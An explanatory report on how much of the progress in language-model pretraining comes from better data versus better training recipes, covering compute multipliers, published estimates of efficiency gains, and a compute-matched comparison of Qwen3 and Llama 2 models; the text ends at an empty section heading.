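# Data versus algorithms: what has driven progress in language-model pretraining

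## How progress in pretraining is measured, and what counts as data

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers build these models in stages. The first and longest is pretraining, in which the model processes a very large collection of text, called the corpus. After each batch of text, a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that it would predict that text slightly better. Later stages use other techniques, including reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. These techniques have driven much of the recent progress in AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most attempts to measure where progress comes from leave out these later stages, partly because developers publish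 little about the computing power they use for them.

Pretraining also takes far less compute (the number of arithmetic operations) to reach a given test score than it did a few years ago. A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calls this effect software progress. The post estimates that the compute needed falls several-fold each year, though the error bars on the estimates it collects run from about 1.1 to 300 times.

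Bengio and colleagues list three inputs to AI progress: compute, algorithms and data. Compute grows when companies buy more chips and run them for longer. Software progress covers algorithms and data together, and the dispute is over how much of it comes from better recipes and how much from better corpora. A recipe includes the network's architecture, the optimiser that adjusts its parameters, the learning-rate schedule and other training choices.

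### Tokens, loss and benchmarks

A program called a tokeniser cuts text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, averaged over a text. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, and lower is better for both. If the probability is typically one in ten, the loss is about 2.3 and the perplexity is 10.

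Developers usually compute the loss on text held back from training. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) notes that when a model sees each piece of a huge corpus only once or a few times, its loss on held-out text from the same corpus is almost the same as its training loss.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks. One of the best known, MMLU, has exam-like questions in 57 academic subjects. Each question has four answer choices, so guessing scores 25%.

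### The compute rule and the 20-tokens rule

The compute for a pretraining run follows from two numbers, the count of parameters N and the count of tokens D that the model processes:

C ≈ 6ND

The result is in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. The factor of 6 is there because each parameter is used in roughly two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and four more when the training algorithm calculates how to adjust the parameters. D counts tokens processed, so a text the model reads twice counts twice.

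A developer with a fixed budget can therefore train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. To find the best balance, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted the loss to a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word isn't always predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by the finite amount of training text. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated from their runs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the compute budget because α and β are nearly equal. If both are 0.35, the best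 ratio is (B/A)^(1/0.35), so a B about 2.85 times as large as A gives 20 tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann's group tested the idea by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU and Gopher 60.0%. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) also found 20 tokens per parameter to be near the optimum on a different corpus, the Pile, which is public and mixes many kinds of source.

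With D = 20N, the compute rule becomes C = 120N². A budget of 1e19 (10¹⁹) FLOPs therefore gives a model of about 290 million parameters, trained on about 5.8 billion tokens. This is tiny by present standards, but much of the experimental evidence on recipes and corpora comes from runs of about this size, because researchers outside the large companies can afford many of them.

"Optimal" here refers only to the cost of training. A company that expects heavy use of a model will often train a smaller one for much longer, since smaller models are cheaper to run. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Meta trained Llama 3 8B on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, nearly a hundred times the rule of thumb.

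### Compute multipliers

Differences in loss are hard to interpret on their own. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%, and halving the loss would take about 10,000 times as many parameters. Because a small improvement in loss can require much more compute, researchers prefer to state progress directly in terms of compute.

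The compute multiplier measures how much less compute a new recipe needs to match an old one's performance. If the old recipe needs 4e18 FLOPs to reach a certain performance and the new one needs 1e18, the multiplier is 4. Holding the recipe fixed and changing the text gives the multiplier of a corpus in the same way. On a graph of performance against compute, the multiplier is the horizontal distance between the old curve and the new one. It is a single number only if the curves are parallel; some changes have scale-dependent gains, which grow or shrink with the size of the run.

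Because multipliers combine by multiplication, the share of credit each improvement gets for saving compute depends on which one the developer adopts first. Suppose a new recipe has a multiplier of 4 and a new corpus has a multiplier of 16, so together they cut the compute needed to reach some score from 64 units to 1. If the developer adopts the recipe first, the recipe saves 48 units and the corpus saves 15, so the recipe gets 76% of the credit. If the corpus comes first, it saves 60 units and the recipe saves 3, so the recipe gets 5%.

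On a logarithmic scale, each improvement's share of the progress is the same whichever comes first. A recipe with a multiplier of 4 halves the compute needed twice, and a corpus with a multiplier of 16 halves it four times, so the recipe accounts for a third of the progress and the corpus for two thirds. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same arithmetic for the transformer, the 2017 network architecture on which nearly all current language models are based. It puts the transformer's multiplier at about 7 and the total gain over nine years at about 20,000. Log 7 divided by log 20,000 is about 20%, which is the transformer's share of the progress. The method assumes that the improvements are independent. If a new recipe helps only on a new corpus, part of the gain comes from the combination and can't be divided between them on any scale.

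### Two yardsticks

A multiplier is always defined at a fixed level of performance, which researchers can measure either by loss on a fixed text or by benchmark scores.

Loss works well for comparing recipes because it is smooth, takes little compute to measure and is sensitive to small improvements. It also predicts performance on other tasks, as long as the corpus stays the same. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) plots loss on general web text against loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions for more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved states of models during training). Changing the corpus shifted the curve substantially. Switching from a transformer to Mamba, a quite different architecture, barely moved it, and model size and optimiser settings had little or no effect. So two models with the same loss should do about equally well on the benchmarks if they were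 trained on the same corpus, whatever their recipes, but may not if their corpora differ. The models trained for the study had only about 420 million parameters, though it also included larger published ones.

Loss is an unreliable way to compare corpora because a model predicts best the kind of text it has learned from. *Rephrasing the Web* (2024) compares models trained on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, with models also trained on rewritten versions of those pages. Adding the rewritten pages worsened perplexity on held-out C4 text by less than one point, but improved it by 50% on average across 21 parts of the Pile. Which corpus looks better therefore depends on the text used for evaluation, and no choice of text is neutral. In *Paloma* (2023), two models trained only on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, had perplexities of 21,652 and 1,409 on code in a music programming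 language. These results reflect what the models' corpora lacked and are almost no guide to how well the models would answer questions in English.

Every model answers the same questions on a benchmark, so we can use the scores to compare corpora, but they are noisy. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tracked models with a billion parameters over the last 30 checkpoints of training, when the models were changing very little. Scores on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, still ranged over 1.7 percentage points. If ten times the compute adds 5 points to a score, for example, an error of 1.7 points changes the multiplier by a factor of more than 2, which is as large as many of the effects researchers are looking for.

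A benchmark's usefulness for choosing a corpus depends on how large this noise is relative to the spread of scores between models. Heineman and colleagues used small models trained on 25 different corpora to predict which corpora would work best for billion-parameter models. Benchmarks differed in how often the small models ranked the corpora correctly, and the ratio of spread to noise explained about 63% of that variation. Averaging scores over several checkpoints helps, as does measuring the probability a model assigns to the right answer instead of counting right and wrong answers.

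Developers can also train models for benchmarks, and averaging does not correct for this. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 pretrained models from before and after November 2023. At equal pretraining compute, the newer models led by 7 percentage points on MMLU and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training on multiple-choice questions or mathematics problems, the lead shrank to about half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant. Their explanation is that the newer models had already practised this kind of task, for instance because developers mixed question-and-answer material into the corpus or chose the corpus by its effect on benchmark scores.

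Reworded copies of test questions in the training data are a related problem. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026) searched all of the post-training text and a 1% sample of the pretraining text of the open model Olmo 3. They found an equivalent of every problem in MBPP, a Python benchmark, and of 76% of the problems in a harder programming set. No standard method for removing test questions caught more than 6.5% of these equivalents. When they trained models further on reworded questions from a reasoning benchmark, at about the rate such copies occur naturally, scores on the benchmark's other questions rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not rise, although one of the comparison tests was so hard for Olmo 3 that it could hardly have shown a gain. The extra training came after pretraining,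 so these experiments do not measure the size of the effect in a pretraining run.

The gains are still real, since a corpus full of exam-style questions does reduce the compute needed to train a model that can answer them. But the resulting compute multiplier applies to exam-style benchmarks and may be much smaller for everything else.

### Where data ends and algorithms begin

Some improvements are hard to classify as data or algorithms, even with a perfect measure of progress. For example, a developer might use a small model to grade web pages and keep only the best tenth. This filter is an algorithm by any ordinary definition, but its output is a corpus. Statistics on published models can't distinguish a cleaner corpus from a training recipe that helps a model learn more from each token, because both show up as the same loss from fewer tokens. Ho and colleagues say their method cannot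 separate them.

Synthetic data, text that a model has written or rewritten, also complicates the accounting of compute, because its quality depends on the model that wrote it, and that model required compute too. The same is true of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the compute. The compute multiplier is about 33 if only the student is counted. Including the teacher brings the total to 103% of BERT's compute, so distillation saves compute only when one teacher serves many students or would have existed anyway. Distillation also reduces the compute needed to reach a known level of ability, but does not by itself raise the highest level that anyone can reach.

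A bigger corpus doesn't necessarily contain better data, and the extra text helps only if the training run would exhaust a smaller corpus. A model that processes 5.8 billion tokens gets no benefit from size alone if its corpus has ten trillion tokens instead of ten billion. Larger runs can exhaust a corpus, but repeating the text works tolerably well for a while. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained a model of 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion tokens, once with fresh text throughout and once with four passes over 44 billion tokens. The loss with repetition was only 0.5% higher. Beyond about 16 passes, the returns from repetition fell very quickly.

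From here on, an improvement counts as data progress if another developer could get the benefit by receiving only the text and training on it with an old recipe. Filtering and synthetic data qualify, though the resources that went into the model that wrote the synthetic text are usually not counted. A larger stock of distinct text also qualifies if it improves results at the same compute. Processing more tokens counts as extra compute, since D is part of 6ND. A new tokeniser is part of the recipe, and so is a better ratio of tokens to parameters, even though it can mean training on far more text.

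Here, "algorithmic progress" means only the part of software progress that comes from better recipes. Much of the literature uses the phrase for all software progress. For example, Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute required to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, and their estimate includes gains from better corpora as well as better recipes.

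## A statistical estimate from 231 published models

Most attempts to divide progress between data and algorithms start from the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues published in 2024. They estimated it by fitting a formula to results collected from about 200 papers, without training any models.

The collection covers more than 400 language models, 25 of which the researchers evaluated themselves. The formula requires a model's perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and corpus size, which the researchers had for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The perplexities come from three standard tests. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 consist of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank is mostly newspaper text. Developers have reported scores on these texts for many years, so old and new models can be compared. The researchers left out distilled models. In the main analysis, they also used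 at most three models from any one paper, which removed about 50 more.

### Adding time to the loss formula

Ho and colleagues start from the loss formula of Hoffmann's group and replace the parameter count N and the amount of text D with "effective" quantities that also grow with the publication date:

N_eff = N × e^(at)

D_eff = D × e^(bt)

L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. If b is 0.7, a model gets as much out of one token as a model from the year before got out of two. The formula has no term for the irreducible loss E, because the researchers could not estimate it well from their data. Adding the term barely changed the estimated rate of progress.

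The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula. They tested each version by leaving out one model at a time, fitting the formula to the others and predicting the omitted model's loss. The version they preferred has a separate A and B for each of the three test texts but the same exponents and growth rates for all of them. Its predictions explain about 91% of the variation in the omitted models' losses.

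Training compute is about 6ND, so the two growth rates, a and b, add up, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2/(a + b) years. In the first version of the paper, the fitted parameters imply that a is about 0.06 and b is about 0.90, which gives a halving time of 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The published median of 8.4 months differs slightly because it comes from refitting the formula to 100 random resamples of the models.

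The fit can't determine a and b separately. Each has a 95% confidence interval that includes zero, and in the resamples one tends to rise when the other falls, so only their sum is fairly stable. The estimate of b is much larger than that of a, which suggests that nearly all the progress came from getting more from each token, and that could be due to better corpora or better recipes. In a footnote to the Epoch AI newsletter post, Anson Ho, the paper's first author, calls this split weak evidence, since small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes put most of the gain in parameter efficiency instead.

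### Eight months, with a wide margin

The two versions of the paper give different estimates and margins of error. The first has a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. In the version for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Ho and colleagues report 6.1 months for their preferred formula, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Pooling the different versions of the formula gives 7.5 months, with a wider interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. The abstract rounds these figures to 8 months and a range of 2 to 22 months, but labels the range a 90% interval, while the text labels it 95%.

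A halving time of eight months means that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year, which later authors usually round to 3. The ends of the wide interval correspond to yearly reductions of about 1.5-fold and 64-fold. The estimate also depends on how D is defined. The main analysis uses corpus size. When Ho and colleagues instead used the number of tokens processed, and dropped the models for which they did not know that number, the median fell to 3.5 months, with an interval of 1.4 to 20.9 months.

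They also tried a simpler method, measuring how much less compute later models needed to match the perplexity of a well-known model. The compute needed halved every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM's perplexity, every 5.9 months for GPT-2's and every 6.9 months for Gopher's. These figures rest on few models, but they suggest that the finding of rapid progress isn't just a result of the formula used.

At the central rate, the compute saving compounds to about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. The compute that developers used grew about a million-fold in the same period, so it accounts for roughly 60% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. The researchers also calculated Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every possible order so that the result doesn't depend on which factor comes first. By this method, larger models and corpora account for 60 to 95% of the improvement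 in performance, and algorithms (broadly defined to include data quality) account for 5 to 40%.

The 22,000-fold saving is an extrapolation that assumes an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. No comparison in the dataset shows a saving of even 10,000-fold, and observing one directly would have required training a 2014-style model with an enormous amount of compute. Later ablation experiments cast doubt on the assumption. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the gain projected from them is 21,400-fold if compute grows as it did historically, but only 155-fold if it stays at 1e18 FLOPs.

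### How much data quality the estimate could contain

The formula accounts for the number of parameters and the amount of text. Anything else that lowered the loss between 2012 and 2023 ends up in a and b, so the estimate is what remains after subtracting the effect of scale. This residual includes new architectures and optimisers, but also better corpora and changes in how models process text. Models now use more preceding text to predict a token, and Ho and colleagues calculate roughly that this could lower the loss each year by 10 to 60% as much as all their measured progress does. Switching from whole words to pieces of words cut perplexity by about 30% in one older network.

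One experiment they cite compared models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on equal amounts of text from different corpora. Including Wikipedia and other high-quality sources lowered perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59, a fall of 32%. The researchers estimate that a year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so this change of corpus was worth about 3.7 years. At a halving time of eight months, that is nearly a 50-fold saving in compute. If every model at the end of the nine years had this advantage and none at the start did, it would explain about 40% of the improvement.

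The early models, however, had an even greater advantage. Developers often trained them only on the training portion of WikiText or Penn Treebank, which closely matched the test text. When developers moved to large web corpora, some left Wikipedia out, and models such as GPT-2 did worse on WikiText as a result. Including Wikipedia became common only later. The match between training and test text therefore worsened and then improved, which could have pushed the trend in either direction. Ho and colleagues expect the net effect to be small.

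This experiment mostly concerns one sense of quality, how closely a corpus resembles Wikipedia. Much of the later work on corpora has had other goals, such as better answers to questions. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that better data probably improves benchmark scores and practical applications rather than perplexity. If that is right, the eight-month figure reflects less of the progress in data than a rate measured on benchmarks would. The figure also excludes distillation by design, and its data end in 2023.

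### Labs with better methods may use more compute, or less

The formula treats all models published at the same time as equally efficient, as if every lab had the same training methods and an equally good corpus. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) points out that labs differ, and that they decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work.

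If the labs with the best methods also train on the most text, their models have a low loss for both reasons. The formula includes only the amount of text, so it overestimates the effect of scale and underestimates the rate of progress in methods. The opposite error can occur if labs with poor methods use more compute to keep up, while labs that are already ahead have less reason to do so.

Whitfill thinks the estimate could be off in either direction but offers some evidence that it is too high. The data-efficiency rate b is how quickly the loss falls each year divided by how quickly it falls with more text. The divisor depends on the exponent β, which is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the recipe fixed but about 0.04 in the fit to published models. As a first pass, Whitfill concludes that the rate of progress could be overstated by a factor of nine. If that applied to the whole rate,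 the halving time would be about six years instead of eight months.

The two exponents aren't directly comparable, though. In the experiments, β describes only the part of the loss that more text can remove. The formula fitted to published models has no irreducible part, so its β describes something closer to the whole loss. If the removable part is a tenth of the loss and shrinks in proportion to D^−0.37, the whole loss shrinks roughly in proportion to D^−0.037. The yearly improvement looks smaller by the same factor, so its ratio to β hardly changes. Ho and colleagues also fitted a version with an irreducible loss and found similar exponents, but that fit put the irreducible loss at about zero, so it doesn't rule out this explanation. Whitfill also says the exponents could differ for many reasons other than selection.

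A simulation gives a more cautious estimate of the bias. Whitfill took the real corpus sizes and dates, assumed true progress of 45% a year in data efficiency, and varied how strongly the quality of a lab's methods was correlated with the size of its corpus. With a correlation of 0.5, the estimated rate was 16.5% a year, and with a correlation of −0.5 it was 93%. The exact numbers depend on how much labs differ, which Whitfill had to assume. But the bias could be as large as the uncertainty shown by the published intervals, which don't account for it.

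### Faster rates on benchmarks

Later estimates mostly use benchmarks, so they can include newer models. A single benchmark covers only a few years, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, and assumed that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. On this scale, GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

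To separate the effect of compute from everything else, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. The models within a family differ in size but share a recipe and a corpus. On average, ten times the compute raised capability by about 0.39 points. Among the most capable models of their time, capability at a fixed amount of compute rose by about 0.30 points a year. That equals the gain from about 6 times as much compute, so 6 is the paper's central estimate of the annual compute multiplier. Measuring the effect of compute within families avoids part of Whitfill's problem, but it relies on only 12 models. The estimate is 4 using only the Llama 2 family and 20 using only Llama 3.1, and the full range is 1 to 50. The central estimate is 9 if the trend is measured on the models with the most efficient methods rather than the most capable models.

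Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, got a much higher figure by asking how quickly others can match a level of performance once somebody has reached it. For each level of an index that averages ten benchmarks, Scher tracked the least training compute that any model had needed so far. The median rate at which this requirement fell was 16-fold a year across levels. An average using weights that Scher chose by judgement was about 60-fold a year.

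The results for individual levels range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, which shows how much a few models can affect them. The highest rate starts with Grok 3, which used a very large amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less, and nobody believes that a week of research made the difference. One commenter argued that the developers of Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods, a situation in which Whitfill expects progress to look too fast. Without those two models, Scher still got a weighted average of 44-fold and the same median, so they don't explain the result. Scher's overall estimate for catching up is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

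Scher's rate also includes more kinds of progress than the 2024 estimate. It includes distilled models and models trained on synthetic data, but leaves out the compute used to train their teacher models. Many of the later models have had reasoning training and use more compute to answer questions, which the analysis ignores. Developers may also have prepared them better for the benchmarks. Catching up can therefore be much faster than progress by the leading labs, which have no stronger model to learn from.

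Other benchmark estimates are closer to the original one. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, relate compute to the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete. They estimate the annual gain at 3-fold, with an interval of 2 to 40.

A comparison of just two models gives a similar range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but scores far higher on MMLU. The Epoch AI post estimates how much more compute the older GPT models would have needed to reach that score, which implies progress of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

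The two models differ in almost every respect, however. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation, gpt-oss-20b is a mixture of experts, with 20.9 billion parameters but only 3.6 billion used for any one token, whereas GPT-3 used all of its 175 billion. If the compute was equal, the 6ND rule implies that gpt-oss-20b processed nearly 15 trillion tokens, about 50 times as many as GPT-3. It also had reasoning training, and OpenAI had five more years to improve the corpus. Some of the gap may reflect practice with exam questions, which accounted for nearly all of the newer models' lead on MMLU in the study by Dominguez-Olmedo's group. The comparison therefore supports a fast overall rate of progress but can't show where that progress came from.

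### An insider's figure, and the charge of double counting

People inside AI companies can see training runs that outside researchers can't. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that labs regularly find compute multipliers, many of about 1.2, some of about 2 and occasionally one of about 10. He cited a 2020 estimate of 1.68-fold progress a year and guessed that it was now about 4-fold.

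Byrnes, who acknowledges having no experience of training language models, finds this hard to believe. Seven years at 4-fold a year would be a gain of about 16,000-fold, yet Byrnes puts improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and its basic settings, at less than 10-fold in total. Byrnes suspects that some of Amodei's multipliers count the same gain twice. For example, a company might run its chips at 60% of their theoretical speed, then buy more chips and drop to 40% because the connections between them become a bottleneck. If its engineers get the figure back to 60%, the company might record a multiplier of 1.5, but that gain is already included in the growth in compute, which is calculated as if the new chips work as well as the old ones.

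Work of this kind saves time and money without reducing the FLOPs a model needs, so it isn't software progress as defined here. Amodei noted that the older figure of 1.68 left out efficiency and hardware, which suggests the newer one may include them. Byrnes allows that some of the multipliers could be improvements in data.

A reply titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* argues against Byrnes's low total by comparing DeepMind's Gopher models with two open families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. It reports a compute multiplier of more than 10 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. None of the three families used distillation or data designed to resemble benchmarks. The comparison is between labs rather than over time, and the corpora differed as well as the training recipes. Still, it shows that large multipliers can come from fairly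 ordinary choices.

### Ho's reassessment

In the Epoch AI post of February 2026, Anson Ho gave a new best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. The guess covers all training compute, including the later stages, and is a personal judgement informed by the earlier studies, not a new calculation. No consensus has formed since then. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page lists no newer estimate of the rate, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on whether governments could still restrain AI development, cites a range of 3-fold to 60-fold.

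Ho also changed position on where the progress comes from. DeepSeek-V3 was released at the end of 2024, almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Ho doesn't think differences in architecture and training algorithms can explain a factor that large, and offers two other explanations. One is that a few improvements save a larger share of compute as training runs grow. The other, which Ho credits to an essay by Beren Millidge, is that "the bulk of this comes from better data", especially synthetic data and distillation.

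The argument from GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 depends on the figure of 10-fold a year. At 3-fold a year, six years of progress would be a factor of about 700, which leaves much less to explain. Stronger evidence is that models kept improving in the year before the post even though training compute grew little. Better data can explain that improvement, but gains that depend on larger training runs cannot. Ho is still not fully convinced that data accounts for the difference, because some of the studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data also found very fast progress.

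## Qwen3 and Llama 2: similar designs trained on different data

In the August 2025 essay that Ho credits, machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge objects to how forecasters divide AI progress into compute and "algorithmic progress", meaning everything that compute doesn't explain. Millidge thinks much of that remainder, though not all, is data progress. In Millidge's view, the main recent advances in method were reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and "mid-training", a late stage of pretraining on specially chosen text. Both depend on having the right data. Millidge considers newer optimisers and finer-grained mixtures of experts minor.

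The essay's best evidence is a comparison of two open model families, Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 and Alibaba's Qwen3 from 2025. Millidge says their architectures and training setups are practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. He thinks a developer with unlimited text like Llama 2's would still need many orders of magnitude more compute to match Qwen3. The essay also cites Microsoft's Phi models, small models trained largely on synthetic text, as a sign of how much performance has improved at a fixed size and compute.

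Millidge expects that a model the size of GPT-4, trained on GPT-3's corpus somehow enlarged to the necessary length, would have done much worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark. Nobody has released such a model, so the gain from GPT-4's better corpus is easy to mistake for a gain from scale. Millidge also points to the large sums that AI companies spend on labelled data.

Millidge acknowledges at the start of the essay that the argument rests on experience rather than detailed evidence and is "theoretically just vibes", and suggests settling the matter by training both old and new recipes on both old and new corpora. But the developers of both model families published enough detail to check the main example.

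### How similar the designs are

Qwen3 and Llama 2 have similar architectures. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) and *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describe transformers with the same activation function (SwiGLU), method of encoding word order (rotary embeddings) and normalisation (RMSNorm, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range).

One difference is grouped-query attention, which saves memory by letting parts of the network share stored information about earlier tokens. All the Qwen3 models use it, but only the two largest Llama 2 models do. It has little effect on quality. Touvron and colleagues trained 30-billion-parameter models with and without it on 150 billion tokens each, and the two performed about equally well. Qwen3 also has an extra normalisation step, QK-Norm, which the Qwen Team added to keep training stable. Qwen3's tokeniser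 has about 152,000 distinct tokens, compared with 32,000 for Llama 2, so a Qwen3 token probably covers more text on average.

The training setups differ more than the essay suggests. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens with a single learning-rate schedule. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3 in three stages: about 30 trillion tokens of general text, then about 5 trillion tokens with more science, code and synthetic data, and finally hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents. It lowered the learning rate faster in the second stage and ran extensive experiments to predict the best learning rate and batch size for each model. These choices are part of the training recipe, although the stages exist mainly to change the data during training.

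### How much of the gap is compute

Qwen3-8B scores 76.9% on MMLU, while Llama 2 7B, which is nearly the same size, scores 45.3%. But Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 18 times as many as Llama 2. By the 6ND rule, Qwen3-8B used about 1.7e24 FLOPs and Llama 2 7B about 8.4e22, a roughly 20-fold difference in compute.

The other Llama 2 models give a rough idea of how much that much compute would raise scores with Meta's own recipe and corpus. All Llama 2 models processed 2 trillion tokens, so the 70B model used ten times the compute of the 7B model, and it scored 23.6 points higher on MMLU. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, 20 times the compute would add about 31 points, which is almost the entire gap between Llama 2 7B and Qwen3-8B. By the same calculation, compute accounts for about three quarters of the gap on GSM8K, two thirds on MBPP, half on BBH (a collection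 of difficult reasoning tasks), and only a quarter on MATH (competition mathematics problems).

A fairer comparison pairs models trained with about the same compute. Qwen3 was trained on many more tokens, so each Qwen3 model in these pairs is about a twentieth the size of its Llama 2 counterpart.

| Model | Compute (10²³ FLOPs) | MMLU | BBH | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.6 | 54.8 | 39.4 | 30.6 | 28.7 | 3.9 |
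| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.3 | 52.8 | 41.5 | 36.6 | 59.6 | 32.4 |
| Llama 2 34B | 4.1 | 62.6 | 44.1 | 33.0 | 42.2 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.7 | 62.6 | 54.5 | 55.4 | 75.4 | 43.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 | 68.9 | 51.2 | 45.0 | 56.8 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.6 | 73.0 | 72.6 | 67.0 | 87.8 | 54.1 |

At equal compute, Qwen3 and Llama 2 score about the same on MMLU, but Qwen3 leads by more than 30 points on GSM8K and by 28 to 41 points on MATH. Each company ran its own tests, and their methods differed. On GSM8K, for example, Qwen showed its models four worked examples and Meta showed eight. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but the gaps on GSM8K and MATH are much larger than that.

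Extending the Llama 2 trend gives a rough estimate of the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match Qwen3-4B. It would need about 1.5 times the compute of the 70B model on MMLU, 5 times on GSM8K, 8 times on MBPP and 14 times on BBH. On MATH it would need about 5,000 times if the average trend continues, or about 60 times if the steeper rise between the 34B and 70B models continues. Millidge's claim of many orders of magnitude is therefore defensible for competition mathematics but wrong for MMLU.

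### What the small models conceal

These multipliers understate how much Qwen's other choices achieved, because Qwen3-4B is far too small for the amount of text it processed, if the aim is to save training compute. It had 9,000 tokens per parameter, against 29 for Llama 2 70B and an optimum of about 20. The loss formula of Hoffmann's group gives an idea of the cost. If both exponents are 0.35, the removable part of the loss is proportional to

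C^(−0.175) × (r^0.175 + 2.85/r^0.175)

where r is the number of tokens per parameter. The part in brackets is about 3.4 when r is 20 and 5.5 when r is 9,000. Making up the difference with compute alone takes a factor of (5.5/3.4)^(1/0.175), or about 16.

So Qwen3-4B should have performed like a well-proportioned model trained with a sixteenth of its compute, but it beat Llama 2 70B. To explain its MMLU score, improvements other than the ratio of tokens to parameters would have to be equivalent to about 24 times as much compute (16 × 1.5). This figure is rough because Hoffmann's group did not fit the formula to models with such a high ratio of tokens to parameters, and the formula predicts loss rather than exam scores. Still, equal MMLU scores at equal compute don't rule out improvement. The Qwen Team used much of the gain to make models that need less compute to run.

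Comparing Llama 3 8B with Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3's predecessor, avoids most of this problem. The two models are nearly the same size, and Llama 3 processed about 15 trillion tokens while Qwen2.5 processed about 18 trillion (half of Qwen3's total), so both used a little over 7e23 FLOPs. The Qwen Team tested both in the same way. Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.2% on MMLU, 85.4% on GSM8K and 49.8% on MATH, while Llama 3 8B scored 66.6%, 55.3% and 20.5%. These gaps must come from the quality of the corpus, the rest of the recipe, or both, because the models are too similar in size and amount of training text for either to explain them.

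The published scores don't separate the effects of those two, but they do show that recipes can matter a great deal. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture of experts that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. It was trained on the same corpus as Qwen3-14B, a dense model that uses all 14 billion of its parameters for each token. The two perform about equally well. The mixture of experts scored 81.4% on MMLU and 59.0% on MATH, and the dense model scored 81.1% and 62.0%. The mixture of experts used about a fifth of the compute, so the change in recipe had a compute multiplier near 5. The benefit might be smaller against a dense model whose size better suited the amount of training text. Still, Millidge's example compares only dense models, so it leaves out one of the largest changes in architecture between 2023 and 2025.

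### Corpora aimed at the tests

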